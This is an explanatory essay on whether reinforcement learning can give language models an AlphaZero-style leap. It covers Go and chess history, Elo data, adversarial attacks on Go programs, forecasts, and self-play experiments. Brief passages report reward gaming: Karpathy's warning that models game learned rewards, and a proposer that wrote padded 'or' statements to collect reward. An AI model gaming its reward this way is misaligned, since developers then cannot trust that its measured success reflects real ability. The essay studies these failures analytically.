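# What would count as an AlphaZero-style leap by language models

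## What AlphaZero did, and five criteria drawn from it

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, presented it in December 2017. It began with random moves and no knowledge beyond the rules, and improved by playing against copies of itself, which researchers call self-play. After hours of training in chess and shogi, and days in Go, it beat programs that were stronger than any human player.

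Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn mostly by predicting human text. Their developers have added a second stage of training by trial and error, and some researchers forecast that this stage will do for mathematics or programming what self-play did for board games. The word "leap" is best reserved for a rise in the quality of the best achievable work to well above that of the best humans. Producing work of the same quality faster or cheaper may matter a great deal to an employer, but it doesn't raise the ceiling, which is the hardest work a system can do with any number of attempts or hours.

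### How the programs learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The game has far too many positions for a computer to search them all, and nobody had found a good formula for who is ahead in a half-finished game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a program that addressed both problems with neural networks, which are large formulas whose internal numbers a training process adjusts. A "policy network" proposed moves and a "value network" estimated who was winning. AlphaGo first learned to imitate the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and in March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four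 games to one.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which no longer learned from human games and merged the two networks into one. This network takes a board position and returns a list of probabilities **p**, one for each possible move, and a number *v*, its estimate of how the game will end. Its weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

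What makes them improve is a tree search. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 short simulations of how play might continue. In each one it walks down the tree of possible moves, at every step taking the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average estimate of the positions the search has reached so far through that move. P is the probability that the network gave the move, and N is how often the search has already tried it. So U is a bonus for moves that have a high P but have seldom been tried. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages along the path. After 1,600 simulations, the program counts how often it visited each move. These counts form a second list of probabilities, **π**, which usually selects much stronger moves than **p** because it is based on looking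 ahead.

The program plays a move according to **π**, does the same for the other side, and goes on until the game ends and the rules give a winner, *z* (+1 or −1). Training then changes the network to reduce

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls its move proposals towards those of the search. The third only keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large. The cycle then repeats, with the improved network guiding the search and the improved search giving the network better move proposals to copy. In each cycle, the network learns from a somewhat stronger player than it is on its own, and the training uses no human moves.

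The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the conditions of Lee's match in Seoul. A second run with a larger network took 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that had begun its training on human games and had beaten top professionals 60 to 0 online.

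Silver and colleagues also ran a control that bears directly on language models. They trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It became better at predicting professionals' moves than the self-taught network ever was, but the self-taught network became the stronger Go player within its first 24 hours of training.

### Elo ratings, and how much of the strength was search

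Players in chess and Go express strength as an Elo rating. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If player A has rating *a* and player B has rating *b*, the formula gives A an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A lead of 200 points therefore means winning about three games in four, and a lead of 400 means winning about ten for every one lost. These are the ratings that Silver and colleagues computed from a tournament between the versions, at five seconds a move:

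| Program | Learned from | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui, 2015) | human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (60–0 online, 2017) | human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | self-play only | 3,055 |

The bottom row gives the rating of the network without search, when it simply plays the move it rates highest. That rating is 2,130 points below the full program's and slightly below that of the version that beat Fan Hui. By the rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Most of the program's advantage over human players therefore depends on search. But search alone was not enough, since earlier Go programs that combined tree search with hand-written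 rules had stalled at strong amateur level.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest rating of any human Go player at no more than 3,900, nearly 1,300 points below the 5,185 rating. The gap comes from games between programs, because a human would lose every game and the results would look the same whether the gap was 1,000 points or 2,000. The figure also rests on the assumption that whoever beats a strong player also beats weaker ones, which later turned out not to be always true.

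### One method, three games

AlphaZero was an attempt to generalize AlphaGo Zero's method. AlphaGo Zero had relied on a Go board looking the same after rotation or reflection, which is untrue of chess, where pawns only move forward. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, and it allowed for draws. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same network design and almost the same settings for all three games. They trained a separate copy for each game, so the method carried over between games but what the program learned did not.

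Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The chess and shogi runs were short partly because 5,000 specialised chips did nothing but generate games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), their first account of the system, reports 44 million training games for chess and 24 million for shogi.

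In the 2018 matches, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the computer shogi champion, and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In chess, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. That is a score of 57%, or a lead of about 50 Elo points, although frequent draws between strong chess programs reduce the rating gaps between them.

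The quality of play jumped in Go, but chess is the weakest of the three cases for such a leap. Deep Blue had beaten the human world champion in 1997, and Stockfish, whose evaluation rules human experts had refined over decades, was far above human level before AlphaZero existed. AlphaZero changed how a chess program could get that strong. In about four hours of training, it surpassed two decades of expert engineering on its own, while examining 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

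### Move 37, and what human players learned

The most famous move by any of these systems was AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised both the commentators and Lee. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022), AlphaGo had put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. It could make this estimate because it had trained on human games.

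Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo Master the following year. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) quotes his verdict that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

Go professionals have learned from machines as well as lost to them, and there is good data on the learning. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, it used KataGo, a free Go program trained much as AlphaZero was, to estimate how much the move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. A move as good as KataGo's scores 100, and one that lowers the chance by two percentage points scores 98. The quality of professional play was comparatively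 flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

Novelty rose too. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals played this novel move earlier in the game. Before then, novel moves had been on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points.

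Memorising the machine's moves doesn't fully explain the players' improvement. When Shin and colleagues excluded the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, where nearly every position is new and there is little to memorise, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the machine's line. Some copying surely went on. Brinkmann and colleagues point to a steep rise since 2017 in how often humans choose the same move as such a program.

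The Go evidence leaves two doubts. It measures quality of play by agreement with KataGo's estimates, and players who study with such programs will drift towards those estimates, although it is hard to think of a better measure. The timing alone also can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but a natural experiment supports that explanation. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

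In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to teach AlphaZero's chess ideas to people. They searched its network for "concepts", represented as directions in the network's internal activity. A direction qualified if the activity along it was consistently higher in the continuation AlphaZero chose than in the ones it rejected. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the condition. They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if an early, weaker version of AlphaZero improved after training on examples of it, and new if patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from human games did.

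Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried chess puzzles built on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural developing move. AlphaZero instead attacks with a bishop just to provoke a small pawn move, retreats, and several moves later gives up its queen for two lesser pieces and a lasting advantage. The sacrifice works only because of that pawn move.

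Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and it is hard to claim more. There was no control group, "correct" meant agreeing with AlphaZero, and of the 13 concepts tested, players got better on 8 and worse on 2. The grandmasters may also have realised that the answers would be strange and started looking for strange moves. Still, they described some of the ideas as new and "not natural", which is roughly the reaction one would hope for if AlphaZero has knowledge that people lack.

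### Superhuman programs that amateurs could beat

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it easily. Its best strategy is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring, a threat KataGo doesn't detect until too late. More search helped surprisingly little. With ten million simulations per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human, KataGo still lost 72% of the games. Human experts learned the strategy and, without computer help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

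The amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the professional who would easily beat the amateur. These players therefore cannot be ranked in a single order of strength, and an Elo rating from ordinary games is a poor guide to play against an opponent looking for weaknesses. AlphaZero's design does not prevent such attacks. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack that won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero playing with search.

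KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, eventually a few tenths of a percent, from positions that showed the ring trick. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes new attackers trained against the patched networks. One of them beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games at a modest search setting, using a different trick that gets KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones. That attack works less well when KataGo searches more deeply, but it showed that the defence had taught KataGo about certain positions and had not fixed the general weakness.

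This is still a leap, because these programs beat anyone who plays normal Go. But their failures show that a system can be far better than the best humans in general and absurdly bad in unusual situations. Getting an easy question wrong therefore doesn't prove that a language model is incapable of a leap.

### How language models train, and where the analogy strains

A language model begins as a network that predicts text. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, most of it by people, split into words and pieces of words. Training adjusts the network to assign a higher probability to the piece that comes next. The result, called a base model, can plausibly continue almost any text. It has learned a great deal of mathematics, law and programming, along with people's mistakes. It resembles the AlphaGo network that imitates expert moves, but many of the people whose writing it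 learned from weren't experts.

Further training on example conversations usually turns the base model into an assistant. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is the stage that invites comparison with AlphaZero. The model receives a problem, such as an equation to solve or a program to write, and makes several attempts, which may each include pages of intermediate reasoning. A program called a checker tests whether each answer is correct. In a common version of the method, training then makes every step of the attempts that pass slightly more probable and every step of those that fail slightly less probable.

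Checkers differ in how much they catch. The simplest compares a final number with the known answer, so it can accept a correct answer reached by a lucky guess or a wrong argument. For code, a suite of tests runs the program and checks its output. Other tasks can be scored, for example by the length of a route or the speed of a program. The strictest checkers are proof assistants like Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs so that a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof is correct for the statement as entered. People still have to decide whether that statement captures the intended problem and whether it matters.

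The most obvious difference from AlphaZero is that a language model starts from human text. It more or less has to, because a network producing random letters would never produce a correct proof and so would never earn a reward. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues warned that expert data may impose a ceiling on systems trained to copy it. But in their own results, AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and then improved by trial and error, reached a rating of 4,858, about 330 points below the self-taught AlphaGo Zero but far above every human.

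Language models' lack of an opponent may matter more. In self-play the opponent is always as good as the learner, so the games never become too easy or hopelessly hard, and they never run out. A language model works through a stock of problems that somebody had to collect or generate. If all its attempts at a problem succeed, there is nothing left to learn from it, and if they all fail, there is no success to reinforce. The model tends to fail every attempt at the hardest problems, which are the ones that would extend its abilities.

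AlphaZero also had the complete, exact rules of each game, so it could simulate the result of any move and determine the winner at the end. Lean comes close to providing this for proofs, and tests partly provide it for code, but no program can certify that a legal strategy or a medical theory is correct. Even in mathematics, the rules determine whether a proof is valid, but not which statements are worth proving.

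The two methods also use different training signals. AlphaZero's network was trained, at every move, to match the results of a search that was stronger than the network alone. The standard method for language models has no such target. It reinforces whatever the model happened to get right, with one reward spread over thousands of steps. Long written reasoning can partly substitute for search, since the model can try one approach, drop it and try another, and researchers have also attached language models to explicit search programs. Experiments are needed to show how far either makes up for the missing target.

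### The five criteria

AlphaZero and its predecessors did several things at once, and people who speak of an "AlphaZero moment" for language models often have only one of them in mind. Pulled apart, they give five criteria:

1. The system's best work is better than the best humans' work by a growing margin, as when the rating of DeepMind's Go programs climbed from 3,739 to 5,185 in about a year and a half.
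2. The gains come from the system's own trial and error, as they must have in AlphaGo Zero, which saw no human games.
3. The system uses methods absent from the human record, such as the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer and that Go players had not known.
4. Experts judge those methods to be new and learn from them, as Go professionals did after 2016 and four chess grandmasters appear to have done in the study by Schut and colleagues.
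5. One training method succeeds across domains, as AlphaZero's did in chess, shogi and Go.

Taken by itself, Move 37 would meet the criterion about methods absent from the human record, but only if one reads "method" carefully. Shin and colleagues found that 99% of Go openings are new by move 21, so almost any 37th move creates a sequence that nobody has played before. This one was unusual because it was strong and a human in that position would hardly ever have chosen it. It would also meet half of the criterion about experts, because they saw at once that the move was new. The evidence that professionals learned from such play took years of later games to collect. A single move cannot show a growing margin or success across domains. Nor can Move 37 show that the idea came from the program's own trial and error, because the version of AlphaGo that played it was first trained on human games.

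## The case that reinforcement learning will produce a leap

Early in 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, defined "Move 37" as a general term for what happens when a system that learns by trial and error finds actions that are "new, surprising, and secretly brilliant even to expert humans". He added that a system can't get there by imitating experts. In a lecture from about the same time, he showed DeepMind's training curves for Go, in which a network that copies human games levels off below Lee Sedol's strength and one that learns by reinforcement surpasses it. He thought language models were only starting to show hints of the second curve.

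Karpathy guessed that a Move 37 in language might be an analogy that no human would have drawn, a new strategy for thinking, or even a private language that suits reasoning better than English. To get there, he said, developers would need a very large and varied stock of practice problems.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of systems will become superhuman by learning mostly from "experience", meaning data that a system produces by acting and observing what happens. David Silver led the AlphaGo team, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

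### The argument in steps

Put together from what several of its supporters have said, the argument runs like this:

1. A system that imitates people can't get far beyond what those people know.
2. A reward for success has no such cap, because it depends on the result and not on whether a person would have done the same.
3. A checker can supply this reward automatically and without limit.
4. Proving a theorem in Lean resembles playing a game with fixed rules, so a method that mastered games should also work for proofs.
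5. Language models start from human text, which is a much better start than AlphaZero's random moves.

Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system by imitation, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People had to test each way of thinking against the world to get past it. This argument is persuasive about the depth of a model's knowledge but less so about its breadth, since a model that has read the textbooks of every field already knows more than any one person.

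Silver and Sutton point out that if experts score a system's proposals in advance, the system can't discover a strategy that the experts undervalue. For example, many who watched AlphaGo play Move 37 thought it was a mistake and would presumably have scored it low, but AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, not spectators' approval.

Language models long lacked a reward of this kind. In August 2024, Karpathy dismissed the usual reward, a network trained to predict which answers people like, as "just a vibe check" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). He wrote that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain and at scale. By December 2025, he was calling reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the major new stage of training that year (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models trained this way had begun to break problems into intermediate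 calculations and to go back and forth between approaches, without anyone showing them how. This is evidence that they learn by trial and error, but not yet that they find methods absent from the human record, because people solve problems in these ways too.

### Where the weight lies

Most of the weight rests on the claim that a checker supplies unlimited reward. It can judge any number of attempts, but it rewards only those that succeed. Suppose a model has one chance in a million of solving a certain problem on each attempt, and training allows a thousand attempts. The chance of at least one success is

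1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000,

or about one in a thousand. Given a thousand problems of this difficulty, the model would probably get a reward on only one or so. If its chance is one in ten, successes are plentiful, but then training may do little more than make the model reliable at something it could already do.

A leap therefore requires that learning from problems within the model's reach repeatedly enables it to solve harder ones. The supply of problems must also keep pace with the model, as AlphaZero's opponent did. Silver and Sutton write that the data must keep improving as the system gets stronger, and that any fixed procedure for generating it "will quickly become outstripped". They propose generating the data through interaction with an environment.

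Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems in formal language. By their account, it first saw about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. That is remarkable for a machine, but the best teenagers still do better, and the best mathematicians better still. The result therefore shows that this kind of training can bring large improvements, but not that it can surpass people. Silver and Sutton also write that AlphaProof proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. Silver helped to build it, so that judgement needs independent confirmation.

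### Proof as a game

Proving a theorem in Lean closely resembles playing a game. The "position" is a list of statements that remain to be proved, together with the assumptions one may use. A "move" is a command, called a tactic. For example, one can use the induction tactic on the claim that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². This replaces the claim with two smaller ones: that the formula holds for *n* = 0, and that if it holds for some number, it also holds for the next. Each tactic proves a statement, replaces it with others, or fails with an error. When the list is empty, the proof is complete, which corresponds to checkmate.

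A language model can propose proof tactics the way AlphaZero's network proposed moves, and a search can look ahead. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes AlphaProof as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm.

Proving theorems differs from playing chess in a few ways. A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, but a tactic can introduce any formula, and the hard part of a proof is often thinking of an intermediate statement that the problem doesn't supply. A game also ends with a result, but when a proof search runs out of time, the system doesn't learn whether the statement is false or true with a longer proof.

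Unlike AlphaProof, most language models trained with reinforcement learning reason in ordinary prose, without a search to correct each step. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, simple reinforcement learning has to work out which of more than 100,000 pieces of text led to the right answer. AlphaProof's success is therefore weaker evidence for a leap by ordinary chatbots than for one by systems that search for formal proofs.

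### Whether to start from human text

Supporters of the forecast disagree about the last step. Karpathy defends starting from text. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly 'bitter lesson' compliant* (2025), he points out that animals don't learn from scratch either, because evolution has given their brains powerful inborn knowledge that random interaction couldn't produce. On this reasoning, training on text does for a language model roughly what evolution does for an animal.

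Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo, and Misha Laskin left DeepMind in March 2024 to found Reflection AI on the same idea. "You get generality from the language models and you get capability from reinforcement learning," Laskin says in a profile by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He knows of no ceiling on reinforcement learning. Antonoglou is more cautious. He concedes "a bit of a leap of faith", since nobody can be sure that the trend will continue at ten or a hundred times the computing power until somebody tries it.

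The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge, a view that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI and some at DeepMind reject. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build what he calls a superlearner. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, describes the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." The system is meant to learn everything, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, through the consequences of its own actions "in a world built to teach it".

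AlphaGo Zero is a precedent for this, since it overtook versions initially trained on human games. But Go came with exact rules, and Ineffable has to build its worlds first. Investors are funding the attempt. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company is valued at $5 billion, and Sovereign AI (2026), a British government body, has also invested. Investors' confidence in Silver is not evidence that the method works.

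Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, whose systems are meant to keep learning while in use. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. So two of the best-known advocates of a leap through reinforcement learning don't expect it from today's language models. If Ineffable succeeded, it would vindicate reinforcement learning but lend little support to the forecast about language models.

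### From mathematics to all intellectual work

The argument is strongest for mathematics, and for code to the extent that tests can check it. Silver and Sutton go much further, claiming abilities beyond those of any human "in many domains". Their claim relies on what they call grounded rewards, measurements of what actually happened. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, a tutor from exam results, and a system looking for stronger materials from measurements of tensile strength. No single number captures what a person wants, so they suggest a second network that combines such measurements to fit the user's goal and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied.

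This is a much weaker checker than Lean. A low resting heart rate is only a sign of fitness, and certain drugs also lower it. Silver and Sutton think feedback from users can often correct such errors over time, though they don't promise a perfect result. Karpathy's experience with learned rewards is less encouraging. In the 2024 passage he warned that a model trained on them for too long finds answers that game the reward.

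Real consequences also take time. Silver and Sutton mention that a new drug would need trials however well designed it was, and that this delay could slow AI's self-improvement. AlphaZero's training games involved no such wait. Even if Silver and Sutton are right about everything, a leap in medicine would probably come well after one in mathematics.

Antonoglou and Laskin expect a superhuman programmer to be able to do any computer work that has a suitable interface, because a language model can operate most software by writing code. Antonoglou thinks the same algorithm would then work in other fields. But a program that can file a legal brief still needs some way of learning whether the brief is any good. Laskin says the reward is fuzzy in most real situations, and he expects the first superintelligent systems to be good at some things and not at others.

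OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has the broadest hopes. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Stratechery, September 2026), he recalls being drawn to the field by the idea of a machine that could find solutions people could not, including how to organise society. But he was describing what inspired him, and he didn't say when it might happen.

### What they predicted, and by when

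In October 2025, Brockman predicted that models would solve hard problems in coding, materials science and medicine within the next year, alone or with top researchers, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman on Move 37* (2025). He presented this as the way to reach Move 37.

The hosts of the talk show TBPN objected that Brockman was conflating faster work with new ideas. A physics professor had used a model to finish a three-month problem in twenty minutes, which the hosts called amplification. They counted an idea as new only if a leading expert would never have had it, however long the expert worked. They still thought that speeding up science by as little as 2% would be enormous. Their distinction separates a leap from faster work, and it exposes a weakness in Brockman's forecast, because solving a hard problem with a well-known method would fulfil it.

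Other forecasts are less precise. According to the press report *Sam Altman thinks AI will have novel insights next year* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive expected AI to produce novel insights in 2026. In spring 2026 Brockman told Big Technology, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models can go was over: "it is going to go to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. NeuronFeed's *Ineffable Intelligence review* (2026) gives Ineffable's forecast for superintelligence as "within years", but NeuronFeed is a product-review site and a second-hand source.

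Karpathy offers weak support for this case at most. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy*, from October 2025, he calls reinforcement learning terrible but much better than everything else, and he puts AGI a decade away.

The last column of this table is an inference from the wording of each forecast.

| Who, and when | Prediction | Due | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
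| Karpathy, early 2025 | a Move 37 for language models is possible in principle | no date | training on huge, varied problem sets yields only familiar methods |
| Silver and Sutton, April 2025 | learning from experience surpasses every human in many domains | "imminent" start, no year | such systems level off at or below the best humans |
| Antonoglou and Laskin, 2025 | superhuman coding first, then other fields | no date | gains flatten as computing power grows |
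| Altman, June 2025 | novel insights | 2026 | experts find nothing new in the year's results |
| Brockman, October 2025 | hard problems solved in coding, materials science and medicine | October 2026 | any of the three fields lacks an example |
| Brockman, spring 2026 | text models lead to AGI | no date | text models stall while another design moves ahead |
| Ineffable Intelligence, 2026 | a learner without human data goes beyond human knowledge | "within years" | its skills stay confined to its training worlds |

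Most of these forecasts would be hard to prove wrong. A disappointing year doesn't disprove a forecast that gives no date, and even Altman's depends on what counts as an insight.

A striking new proof in 2026 isn't enough to support the case for reinforcement learning. A laboratory can also improve a model's mathematics with more text, a larger network, longer working time or a better search program, and readers can't tell from the finished proof which of these made the difference. A more direct test is to give a model the same problems and the same large number of attempts before and after reinforcement learning, and see whether the trained version solves any that the earlier version never does.

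## The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens what is there

Sceptics mostly accept that reinforcement learning makes language models better. They think it works by elicitation, which means it raises the probability of answers the base model could already produce. A leap would need expansion, the ability to solve problems that the base model could not solve in any feasible number of attempts. If the sceptics are right, trained models will do expert work faster and more cheaply, but the limit of what they can do will stay roughly where it is.

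Thane Ruthenis gave a detailed statement of this view in *A Bear Case*, a March 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to turn language models into reliable tools for certain fixed tasks, but expected the models to fail outside those tasks. On this view, a model can solve a scattered set of problems whose solutions appear in its training data, plus problems very similar to them.

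Four arguments support the forecast, and any of them could fail without taking the others with it.

### Training can reward only what a model already produces

A model has to find a correct answer before reinforcement learning can make that answer more probable. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article about researchers looking for alternatives to language models, concludes that most of what these models know still comes from human text and that training against a checker only refines how they reason over it.

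A simplified calculation shows why "sharpening" is a fair word. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability *p*, and training adjusts a single number θ, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). The average reward is *p*, and training pushes on θ in proportion to the slope

dp/dθ = p(1 − p).

At a success rate of one half, the slope is 0.25. At one in a million, it is about 0.000001, so the average update is 250,000 times smaller. Many methods rescale the rewards, which changes these numbers, but no rescaling helps when every attempt fails.

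The best reply is that merely sharpening each step of a long solution can expand what a model is able to solve. Say a proof takes ten steps and the model finds each one, independently, one time in ten. It will find the whole proof once in ten billion attempts, which in practice means never. If training on easier problems raises the chance of each step to one in two, the model will find the proof about once in a thousand attempts. The reply fails if the model has no chance of finding some step, perhaps because that step needs a concept the model cannot form.

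In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to supply such intermediate steps deliberately. They gave a small model 3,323 problems in Lean, from school to undergraduate level. For each problem the model had not yet solved, a second copy of the model wrote an easier, related one for practice. Ordinary reinforcement learning had left 1,346 problems unsolved after 4 million attempts. With the practice problems, the model solved almost 10% of those, though it took 8 million attempts. After 200 rounds it had solved more of the full set than a model almost a hundred times its size.

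This is modest evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. The small model had 1,600 attempts at each problem by round 200, while the large one had four. The small model had also been through extensive reinforcement learning in Lean before the experiment began, so the comparison doesn't show what its base model could have done. To learn that, researchers would have to measure the base model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

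### Without an opponent, somebody has to set the problems

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it always had an opponent of its own strength. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* explains why this is hard to copy with language models. Self-play is theoretically guaranteed to lead to optimal play in competitive games, but most language tasks, such as writing a summary for someone, are partly or fully cooperative.

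One substitute is to let a model write its own problems. A "proposer" writes them, a "solver" attempts them, and reinforcement learning trains both. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with short computer programs, using one model in both roles. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver is given part of this and has to work out the rest, for example the output or an input that would produce it. Running the code checks the answer, so nobody has to mark it.

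The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

A task that the solver gets right once in eight tries earns the proposer a reward of 0.875. One that it gets right seven times in eight earns 0.125, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing. The proposer therefore learns to write tasks that the solver can only occasionally solve, and these should get harder as the solver improves, so in principle the proposer can take the place of AlphaZero's opponent.

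Two models initially improved their average mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points after training on programming tasks they had written themselves. It is less clear how long such gains continue.

R-Zero, another system from 2025, has the solver answer each question several times and counts the most common answer as correct, instead of checking answers with a program. The proposer gets the highest reward when about half of the answers agree. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked R-Zero for ten rounds on a small model. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by round three and then fell to 34.60.

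A badly posed question can produce disagreement just as a hard one does. Li and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, inspect samples of the questions, and the share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions with a middling level of agreement, made this worse. Under 28% of the questions it kept in round five were valid. The proposer also repeated itself, and three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from that round. The penalty for repetition compared wording, so it missed the same problem phrased differently. By round ten, the most common answer was right for only about 2% of the valid questions, so the solver was mostly learning from wrong answers.

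To check whether invalid questions were part of the cause, Li and colleagues repaired the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273. Training on the repaired set gave a final score of 49.91, against 46.54 for the original. They then built R-Quest, which teaches the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the base model to spot repeats. R-Quest reached its best score, 51.92, in round ten. The solver wasn't wholly self-taught, since it first learned to recognise invalid questions from examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled.

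A perfect checker doesn't remove the problem. In the Lean experiments by Bailey and colleagues, a proposer rewarded only according to the solver's success rate began to write long conclusions that joined many alternatives with "or". The solver could prove many of them, but they hardly helped with the target problems. Bailey and colleagues therefore added a "Guide", another copy of the model, which scored each practice problem for relevance and clarity. When they froze the proposer instead, the solver soon mastered most of the problems the proposer could produce, much as Silver and Sutton had warned about any fixed source of data.

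Other experiments vary a good deal:

- *R-Diverse* (2026) reports the same early collapse of R-Zero, and a modified version that improved for all five rounds tested.
- *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained models to search for information and saw performance peak within about 50 training steps.
- *MM-Zero* (2026) trained models that also handle images, and they were still improving in round five.
- *RemoteZero* (2026), on geographical reasoning, levelled off by round six on a fixed pool of questions but kept improving when the pool kept doubling.
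- Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, trained a judge alongside the proposer and solver, and report gains through at least ten rounds.

Rounds differ in length between systems, so the last column is a rough guide only.

| System | What it practised | How long it improved |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, as run by Li and colleagues | mathematics | until round 3; below its starting point by round 10 |
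| *Dr. Zero* | searching for information | mostly in the first 50 steps; little or nothing after the second round |
| *RemoteZero* | geographical reasoning | about 6 rounds, longer with more questions |
| *MM-Zero* | reasoning about images | still improving in round 5 |
| R-Quest, by Li and colleagues | mathematics | best score in round 10, the last |
| *J-Zero* | tasks with and without checkable answers | at least 10 rounds |
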